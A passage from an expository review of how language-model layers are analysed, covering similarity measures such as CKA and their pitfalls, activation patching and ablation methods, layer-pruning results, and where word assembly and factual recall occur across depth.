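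*Intrinsic dimension* and *matrix entropy* describe a single layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the states vary locally. Many estimators calculate it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a state multiplies the number of neighbours by eight, the dimension there is 3, because 2³ = 8. States along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if hundreds of coordinates change along it.

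Matrix entropy measures how evenly the states spread over their main directions:

H = −Σ p_i · log2 p_i

where p_i is direction i's share of the total squared length of the states. Four states of equal length at right angles to each other have an entropy of 2 bits. Four identical states have an entropy of 0.

| Measure | Detects | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Changes in the large-scale arrangement | Rotation, overall scale, most changes along minor directions |
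| RSA with ranks | Changes in which pairs are most alike | Stretching that keeps the order of the pairs |
| Neighbour overlap | Local regrouping | Distances between groups |
| Intrinsic dimension | Local directions appearing or collapsing | Which input has which state |
| Matrix entropy | Concentration in a few directions | Which input has which state |

If a layer randomly shuffled its states among the inputs, the last two measures would not change, but the other three would show almost no similarity to the previous layer.

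### Why middle layers make better embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector for searching, sorting or comparison. People usually take embeddings from a language model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB): ten on classification, nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking and three on deciding whether two texts match. The models included the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, the bidirectional BERT, and Mamba, which processes text recurrently instead of using attention.

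On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers inflates the gain somewhat, but can't plausibly account for 16%. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), also reported an average gain of at least 2%.

Odonnat and colleagues found a much smaller gain, about half a point, when they moved their text probes from the last layer to 60% depth in the residual stream. The difference in tasks may explain this. A trained probe can give zero weight to a direction that is irrelevant to the property it predicts, but clustering and sentence similarity usually rely on the raw distances or angles between vectors, so an irrelevant direction with large values can badly distort the results. A probe may therefore still be able to read a text's topic from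 the last layer, even if texts there are arranged mainly by their likely next words.

Skean and colleagues computed seven metrics at each layer:

- Prompt entropy is the matrix entropy of the token states within one text.
- Dataset entropy is the same for the averaged states of many texts.
- Effective rank is a related count of the directions in use.
- Curvature is the average angle between successive steps from one token's state to the next.
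- InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME test in different ways whether two copies of a text with random typos stay recognisably similar.

Across the layers of Pythia-410M, all of the metrics compared with task performance were strongly associated with it. The associations were strongest for DiME, curvature and InfoNCE in Pythia-410M, and for LiDAR and dataset entropy in BERT. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Pythia-410M has only 24 layers and both the metrics and the scores change smoothly with depth. Two unrelated curves that both bend in the middle layers would also correlate.

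Skean and colleagues attribute the middle layers' good performance to compression. They argue that training a model to predict the next token pushes these layers to filter out irrelevant detail and keep the features that matter. In Pythia, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. This dip grew during training, and it was deeper in larger models and in prompts with repeated tokens. Of five image transformers, only AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had both a dip in entropy and its best accuracy at intermediate layers.

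Their own comparison of architectures doesn't fit this explanation very well. BERT's entropy stayed high and Mamba's was fairly flat, but in both models the intermediate layers still outperformed the last layer. Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, so this training doesn't always produce the dip. Decoder-only transformers almost surely keep every prompt distinguishable, so "filtering out" can only mean that some details become less prominent.

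### One token can cause the dip

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the dip to a single token. (Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both this paper and *Layer by Layer*.) In many models, the size of the first token's state grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers and stays that large through the middle layers.

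This alone is enough to collapse the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the largest direction's share of the total squared length is at least M/(M + R). If we stretch one of the four perpendicular states from before to 30 times its length, its direction accounts for 900/903, or 99.7%, of the total. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.04, even though the other three states have not changed.

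They also tested the cause directly by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, which stopped that token's state from growing. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Some other models develop the huge state in several stages, and removing just one stage only partly reduced the dip.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the middle layers, from about 20% to 85% of the depth, as a compression stage that suits embedding tasks. But a dip in entropy caused by one token is poor evidence that the model has simplified the rest of the text. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would be a simple check. To test whether compression improves the embeddings, one could block the first token's growth and rerun the embedding tasks. If the middle layers still did best, this kind of compression would not be the reason.

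### Three kinds of change in 31 models

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) measures several kinds of change on the same inputs, using 31 models and 30 MTEB tasks. The first measure takes the main directions at each layer, as many as are needed to cover 95% of the variance in the last layer, and records how far this set turns from one layer to the next (its speed) and how sharply its path bends (its curvature). The second is the overlap between each text's 20 nearest neighbours at adjacent layers. The third links each text to its near neighbours, finds the groups that form as longer links are allowed, and computes the mutual information between these groups and those at the last layer.

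| Model family | Models | Depth of sharpest bend | Rise in neighbour overlap, first third to last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional embedding models | 13 | 56% | 0.015 |
| Decoder-based embedding models | 12 | 89% | 0.144 |
| Base language models | 6 | 78% | 0.121 |

Jiang and colleagues interpret this as bidirectional models concentrating their processing in the middle, while decoder-based models settle their neighbourhoods towards the end. Their results for individual models support only the claim about decoder-based models. In the 13 bidirectional models, the sharpest bend was anywhere from 8% to 99% of the depth, and only three had it in the middle third. The 56% is an average of early and late peaks. In all 12 decoder-based embedding models, the sharpest bend was between 87% and 95% of the depth, although eight of these models are versions of Mistral-7B and so are hardly independent.

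The speeds are hard to compare between models. If a model needs r directions to capture 95% of the variance, the distance between two layers can't exceed (π/2)√r, so a model that needs more directions can have a higher speed. GPT-2's average speed was 2.2 and Mistral-7B's was 11.5, but this may only mean that a few directions dominate GPT-2's last layer. Dividing by √r would make the comparison fairer. The same issue might inflate the correlation the paper reports between embedding models' benchmark scores and the distance from their first layer to their last (an average rank correlation of 0.64 across 25 models).

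They also tested whether the measures can identify layers that a model doesn't need. For five models and three tasks, they skipped the layers that were most redundant by each measure, always keeping the first and last three. When they skipped 10% of the eligible layers, choosing those with the most stable neighbourhoods lowered scores by 14.9% on average, while choosing at random lowered them by 4.1%. So a layer can leave nearly all neighbourhoods intact and still be important. Choosing the layers whose groups already matched the last layer's worked better when they skipped more layers. At 20%, it lowered scores by 6.1%, compared with 12.1% for random choice. Most of that advantage was in the bidirectional models, and the test included only one base language model.

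### When a similarity score misleads

A single unusual input can determine the CKA between two layers. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues started with two identical representations and moved one input in one of them. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), this lowered CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate.

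For example, suppose one layer represents 100 texts with a single feature, which is −1 for half the texts and 1 for the other half. A second layer keeps this feature and adds another that is 100 for one text and 0 for the rest. The CKA between the layers is 0.02, even though the original feature still classifies every text correctly. Researchers can check for this effect by dropping the inputs with the longest states, or scaling all states to the same length, and seeing whether the score changes. Comparisons of token states should exclude the first token from the outset.

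An outlying dimension can also have the opposite effect and make two layers look alike. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has 50 other directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. The shared direction holds two thirds of each layer's variance, but CKA is 0.995. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that CKA depends on the square of a direction's variance, while a related score, the normalized Bures similarity, depends on the variance itself. The Bures score in this example is 0.67. A large gap between the two scores suggests that a few directions dominate, and recomputing CKA without those directions will show how similar the layers are in the rest.

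High scores can also come from having too few texts. With n texts and p random, unrelated features per layer, CKA is about p/(n + p), which is 0.89 for 500 texts and 4,096 features. Hidden states usually concentrate in far fewer directions, so the bias is smaller in practice, but it can still make a heatmap look uniformly bright. Shuffling the order of the texts in one layer shows how large the bias is, because any similarity that remains is spurious. Debiased versions of CKA, such as the one in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), reduce the bias by leaving out each text's similarity with itself.

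Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations can serve the same function while their CKA tends to zero, simply because they duplicate features differently. Suppose two layers contain the same uncorrelated features, a and b, at equal strength. If one layer has 100 copies of a and one of b, and the other has one copy of a and 100 of b, their CKA is 0.02, even though a later layer could read both features from either.

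*Model stitching* checks more directly whether two representations are interchangeable. It feeds the states from one network's early layers into another network's later layers, usually through a small learned map, and measures how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that stitching results can conflict substantially with CKA. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's behaviour depends on a change between two of its own layers has to undo the change and check whether the output differs.

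## Testing which layers a behaviour depends on

A probe can decode information that the model does not use, as Sharma and colleagues found with the nesting depth of brackets. To learn whether a behaviour depends on a layer, researchers have to change something in that layer and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Interventions, from coarse to precise

The coarsest intervention is to skip a whole layer. The researcher sets h(l+1) = h(l), so the next layer receives the same state the skipped layer did. Swapping two neighbouring layers is gentler, because both still run, but in the opposite order. Both interventions change everything a layer does for every token at once, so a fall in accuracy can't show which of the layer's functions the task needed.

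Ablating one component at a time can show which part of a layer a behaviour depends on. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B, then removed only the attention step or only the MLP step. At layer 18, removing the MLP step lowered maths accuracy about as much as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention step had little effect. At layer 15, both steps contributed.

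A single direction is a narrower target still. If w has length 1, then

h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes the state's component along w and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that w separates plural subjects from singular ones, with a dot product of 7 for plural and 5 for singular. Ablation sets both to 0. This erases the difference, but 0 is also far from any value that the later layers met in training, so the model may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with number. Setting the dot product to the average, 6, avoids most of this problem. Deleting a whole layer causes the same trouble on a larger scale, because every later layer then receives states that the full model would never produce.

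### Patching between matched prompts

*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from a run on another real prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends it over ablation in most situations. For the cabinet example, the clean prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet". The researcher then does three things:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the hidden state at every layer and position.
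2. Run the corrupted prompt and record its output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replace the state at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

The measure is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 4.5/6, so the patch closes 75% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the difference. The effect can be below 0 if the patch makes the output worse than in the corrupted run, or above 1 if it overshoots the clean run.

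Repeating this for every layer and position gives a grid of results, some of which are known in advance. The prompts differ only in the second word, so patching the embedding there restores 100%. Patching the last position after the final layer also restores 100%, because the prediction depends only on that position. The informative layers are the ones in between where the effect fades at "keys" and grows at "cabinet". In those layers, attention carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model makes its prediction.

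The state at layer 12 includes everything the earlier layers added, so a score of 75% there doesn't mean that layer 12 alone produced 75% of the effect. To measure layer 12's own contribution, the researcher has to patch only the output of its attention or MLP step.

The measured effect of a patch also depends on the score. If "are" and "is" are the only possible answers, the logit differences of 4, −2 and 2.5 correspond to probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92% for "are", so the same patch restores 93% of the gap in probability but 75% of the gap in logits. Accuracy can miss partial effects completely, because it changes only when the answer flips. If two layers each restore 30% of the logit gap, patching either one alone leaves the difference at −0.2 and the answer at "is", so both layers look irrelevant. If their effects add up, patching both brings the difference to 1.6 and the answer flips.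 *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including at least one score that is roughly linear in the logits, since most patching effects add up on that scale.

### What the corrupted prompt tests

A patch can reveal only information about number when the corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet", because nothing else differs. If the corrupted prompt were "The boxes near the cabinet", the model would favour "are" in both runs, leaving almost no gap to close. "Yesterday it rained all day" would produce a gap, but a patch could close it by supplying either the subject's number or just the fact that the sentence has a noun phrase that still needs a verb. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.

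Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words, as researchers have done to trace where models retrieve facts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares this with swapping in a matched word. In one test, the model had to work out which of two people a sentence should name next. Adding noise to one mention of a name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 48% to 13% over 500 prompts. But a noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any word, and the states it produces may be outside the range the later layers can handle. Swapping a word produces an ordinary sentence with its own natural answer, which can be used as the wrong token in the logit difference. Either prompt in the pair can serve as the clean one, so the experiment can run in both directions.

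### Restoring and disrupting

A researcher can also put a corrupted state into a clean run and see how much of the behaviour is lost. This tests whether the clean state is necessary to keep the behaviour, whereas restoring a clean state in a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

These can give opposite answers. Suppose that two attention heads can each bring the plural from "keys" to "cabinet":

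| How the model uses the two heads | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Disrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Full recovery | No change |
| It needs both | No recovery | Full loss |

A researcher would conclude that neither head matters in the first row if they only disrupted heads, and in the second row if they only restored them. A patch is also "sufficient" only in combination with everything the corrupted prompt still provides. For example, a patch that restores "are" doesn't have to contain the information that a verb comes next, because both prompts provide it.

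### When later components compensate

Redundancy can also appear only after an ablation, when a later component changes its output to compensate. Suppose that head A adds 3 to the lead of "are" over "is", and a later head B adds 1. When a researcher ablates A, B adds 3 instead. The lead falls only from 4 to 3, so A seems to contribute 1 rather than 3. To detect this, the researcher can ablate A again while holding B at its original output. The lead then falls to 1, and the difference of 2 between the two results is B's compensation. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when they held the J-space coordinates fixed during their swaps.

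Researchers call this *self-repair*. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier observations of it as evidence that models contain parallel paths to the same result. Some compensation could also be a side effect of the architecture. If A's output makes up much of the final state's length, removing it makes the final normalisation scale up what remains. If a later component normally erases part of A's output, it has less to erase once A is gone. A small effect after ablation can therefore mean either that the model never needed the component or that something else compensated for its removal.

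### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text, deleting each layer in turn and, separately, swapping each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers tended to be more robust. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, which suggests that some of their operations can happen in either order.

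By contrast, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions and spread the probability over many tokens. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did the same. The first layer may be fragile because it acts as an extension of the embedding table, so without it all later layers receive states unlike those in training.

From these results and some further measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages:

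| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build richer features from the context | Probes and patching have their largest effects; the logit lens shows little progress towards the answer |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | The logit lens starts to approach the final output; "prediction neurons" appear |
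| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer useful and adjust confidence | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

A prediction neuron is an MLP neuron whose output strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron is one whose output strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the network and were densest about 85% of the way through, while suppression neurons were densest in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues call the third stage an ensemble because many neurons seem to jointly determine the next token. A probe on a group of prediction neurons was better at predicting whether the next token would be "ing" than a probe on any single one.

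The deletions and swaps alone show only that the model is sensitive to changes in its first and last layers and robust to changes in the middle ones. The evidence for the border in the middle comes partly from the logit lens, where a change in the format of the states at that depth would look much like the start of prediction. Lad and colleagues also describe the borders as fuzzy and the stages as averages over many tokens. They suspect that GPT-2 tolerated deletion better than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and partly because its layers have fewer parameters. If so, the damage from deleting a layer depends on how the model was built as well as on what the layer does.

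### Pruning the deeper layers

Another 2024 result made deep layers look much less important. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of layers. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output states pointed in the most similar directions, which was usually deep in the stack. They then briefly fine-tuned the shortened model to repair the mismatch where the layers had been removed.

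Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Fine-tuning only moderately extended the flat region, so the remaining layers had not simply relearned the exam.

Other measures got worse much sooner. The average log loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, even while the exam score stayed flat. In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the shallow layers probably store much of the knowledge and that the deeper ones may be needed for reasoning.

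### Late layers that work independently

The deep layers of a model could be building on each other's results, or each could be making its own small correction to the prediction. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. If c(l) is what layer l adds to the stream and c′(l) is what it adds after the skip, the change is

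‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' contributions a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. In another version, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a second-half layer then had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and computes little that the model uses again.

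They also found no sign that harder problems use more depth, either on maths problems of five difficulty levels or on questions requiring different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. When they compared two Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, linear maps between the two models' layers worked best when the layers were at the same relative depth. They interpret this as the larger model spreading the same computation over more layers. The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a linear map can predict most of a state and still miss a small part that contains a new computation.

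In Claude, the J-lens showed the intermediate steps of a sum becoming readable one after another in the second half of the layers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that this half only refines predictions. But this result comes from a readout rather than an intervention, and the models differ, so the two findings may both be right. Csordás and colleagues also found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture doesn't require a fixed depth of computation.

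### How the scoring changes the result

Most evidence that deep layers are dispensable comes from multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood. The evaluator computes the probability of each option and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest. This can hide a lot of damage. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of the right answer, C, from 10 to 5, lowers the next best option from 7 to 4, and raises "the" from 2 to 8. Likelihood scoring still counts the question as correct because C has a higher logit than the other options, but if the model had to write its answer, it would begin with "the".

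Longer answers also give a model more chances to make errors. If a damaged model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, it gets 99% of one-token answers right but finishes only 37% of 100-token solutions without such a mistake.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the same exam, MMLU, in three ways. With two forms of likelihood scoring, scores fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed. When the model had to generate the answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Changing only the scoring method therefore changed which layers seemed important.

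They report figures for other tasks, given here as the largest fall from removing one layer:

| Task | Scoring | Model | Largest fall in accuracy | Sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | 30 points | Early |
| Looking up a stored value | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | 80 points | First few |
| MathQA, multiple-choice maths | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 points | Early to middle |
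| GSM8K | Generation | Qwen3 8B | More than 50 points | Several, such as 6, 23 and 35 |

Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3 8B, counting from 0. Accuracy computed a second way, from cross-entropy, falls by 50 points on HellaSwag and 8 on MathQA. The rows differ in both task and scoring, and sometimes in model, so we can't tell from them how much of the contrast comes from the scoring. The fall on MathQA may also be small because the model's accuracy was already low. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was most sensitive in its shallow and middle layers, so even generated maths answers don't always depend mainly on the deepest layers.

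### Arithmetic depends on particular layers

Nepal and colleagues had models write their answers to both maths problems and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, which made the scoring more consistent. Removing the most important layer lowered maths accuracy by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA were 10% to 30%. The critical layers for maths were layer 23 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. These layers were largely the same in the base models and in versions trained further by instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning.

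Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluent explanations but got the arithmetic wrong. On one problem it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. But trivia answers can be much shorter than maths solutions, so answer length could explain some of the difference between the two tasks.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, ruled out this possibility by asking questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scoring only the first token of the answer, a single digit. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused large drops in scores on 200 of these questions. Removing a layer also doesn't always damage longer texts. Summaries of news articles stayed mostly stable when single layers were removed, while scores on maths and code fell sharply when particular layers were removed. In Qwen, removing layer 23 also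 led to many more mismatched brackets in code.

Further training only partly repaired the damage from removing layers. After Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of Llama's layers and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the original model, it kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on generative ones. Even training all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own practice problems raised Llama's GSM8K score only to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. More elaborate training might recover more, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible.

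Neither the task nor the scoring method alone fully explains how pruning affects accuracy. Gromov and colleagues found that HellaSwag accuracy fell as soon as they began pruning, even though HellaSwag uses likelihood scoring. Exam accuracy stayed flat when the model had to write out its reasoning first, but it started at only about 43% in that format, compared with 69% without the written reasoning. Removing a block of layers is also a different test from removing a single layer. If two layers can replace each other, removing either one has little effect, and their importance shows only when both are removed.

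The claim that deep layers do little is therefore well supported only for multiple-choice knowledge tests, and only up to a limit on pruning that varies between models. It doesn't extend to arithmetic or code, where a single layer more than 80% of the way through Qwen 2.5 7B can be essential. When predicting ordinary text, loss rises steadily as layers are pruned, which is evidence that the deep layers contribute.

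## Where word meaning, facts and abstract rules emerge

According to the usual account, a model assembles words in its early layers, retrieves facts about them a little later, and computes abstract relations around its middle layers. The evidence fits this order fairly well, but the exact depths are less certain because researchers measured each kind of content with different methods, at different token positions and in different models.

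### Joining word pieces

Tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean little by themselves. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In a decoder-only model, only the last piece's position has access to all the others, so the model has to form its representation of the whole word there.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", split them into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and compared the state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. At layer 15, the nearest embedding belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases. For words without their own token, they inserted the last piece's state into a prompt telling the model to repeat the word. The model succeeded in 64% of cases with states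 from layers 5 to 7, but it failed on 22.6% of the words no matter which layer the state came from.

As a model assembles a word from its tokens, the individual tokens become harder to identify. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify the current token and the ones just before it. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Strictly speaking, the information about the tokens is still present, but a linear probe can no longer recover it.

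Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which components join the pieces of a split word. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well and "error" badly, measured by how closely the state near the end of the stack matches the one for the unsplit word. The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. Copying the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the result 53% of the way towards "poor". Copying any other layer's attention or MLP output had a smaller effect.

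Another test used pairs of words that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers they took depended on how the model encodes position. They took one to five layers in models with rotary encodings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position.

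The two papers disagree about whether the MLP looks the word up or computes it. Kaplan and colleagues favour a lookup. They removed the MLP outputs in which the full word was readable, about 5% of layers, and the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing random MLP outputs had little effect. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup because scaling up the MLP output improved the result gradually, with no threshold. But they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it. Adding a looked-up vector at half strength could also give a partial improvement, so this test doesn't rule out a lookup.

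Different tests also place word assembly at very different depths in the same model:

| Test on Llama 2 7B | Depth |
|---|---|
| Patching the state closes 80% of the gap for a two-piece word | Layer 2 |
| The model can best repeat a multi-piece word from the state | Layers 5 to 7 |
| A nearest-neighbour classifier best separates real words from shuffled pieces | Layer 13 |
| The state most often matches the whole word's input embedding | Layer 15 |

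By layer 2, the state has enough information for the later layers to finish the word, but it doesn't yet look like the word's own embedding. (The patching result covers only words that also have their own token, so it may not hold for rare words and names.)

### One word with two meanings

A whole word can still be ambiguous. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the states of words such as "bank" in pairs of sentences, using GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. The cosine distance between the two states peaked in the middle layers and then fell. In Qwen, the median was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. The next-token predictions read from the same states with the logit lens kept moving apart until the final layer.

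They also swapped the states between sentences. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the other sentence, compared with 66% to 79% in the middle layers. The late result is unsurprising because, with few layers left, the state at a position almost completely determines the prediction there. But it shows that two late states can have a fairly small cosine distance and lead to very different predictions.

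The study is weaker evidence about where models resolve a word's meaning. One listed pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which differ only after "pen", so the states at that word must be identical at every layer. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue also comes after "bank". Some of the distance therefore probably reflects different preceding words rather than different meanings.

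As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the distance for words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". This distance was much smaller, but these sentences reuse the same few words. A better control would be two differently worded sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

### Recalling a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows (the probabilities are from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023)):

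1. Run the prompt and save all the states. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, restore one saved state, and measure how much of the probability returns.

In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, here the "le" of "Needle", recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

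In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed this into a three-step account based on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. First, early MLPs add many attributes of the Space Needle to the state at "le", including ones irrelevant to the prompt. Second, information about the relation, "is in the city of", reaches the last position of the prompt. Third, attention at the last position extracts the matching attribute, "Seattle". The first step usually can't happen before the end of the name because, as Feucht and colleagues note, "Space" could also be the start of "Space Jam".

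Later work supports the importance of the last subject token but makes the exact layers less certain. To measure the effect of MLPs, researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together. In the Seattle example they restored ten, about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL, so a peak in the measured effect can't identify a single layer.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing in GPT-J and found that attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, which was not seen in GPT-2 XL. The paper attributes this effect to the model recognising the subject's name. That fits the results on word pieces, since GPT-J uses rotary position encodings and GPT-2 XL uses learned ones.

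A restored subject state may therefore help partly by identifying the subject, rather than by already containing the answer. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama 2 for the capitals. Removing the MLP outputs that contained the country's name reduced accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random ones reduced it to 74%. In such cases, a model can fail to recall a fact because it did not combine the parts of the word.

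### Two lookups in one pass

Some questions require looking up two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that models identify Lennon in early layers and begin the second lookup only afterwards. By then, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed to identify Ono as his spouse.

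They tested this by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the second lookup more layers to run in. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on how often a late second lookup caused the error, because a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counts if copying between any one pair corrects the answer.

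The concept swaps in Claude support the same order, since swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer. But Claude also computed the steps of a sum in its later layers, so a model can sometimes finish a computation that starts late. This was arithmetic in a much newer model, so it doesn't contradict the finding about facts.

The results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that models don't use more of their depth for questions with more steps. If so, a model that starts the second lookup too late can't make up for it with extra layers. Writing out "John Lennon" first avoids the problem, because the model then processes the name starting from the first layer.

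### English or a shared concept space

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models on non-English prompts. In the middle layers, the readout already had the right meaning but favoured the English word for it, and the word in the right language took over only in the later layers. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts in a space that is shared between languages but closer to English than to the others, though the result might also mean that the model translates everything into English.

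The logit lens can't easily distinguish these. Suppose a state for the concept of a flower gives a logit of 3 to "flower" and 2 each to the French and Chinese words for it. Among the three words, "flower" gets a probability of 58%, even though the state is strongly associated with all of them.

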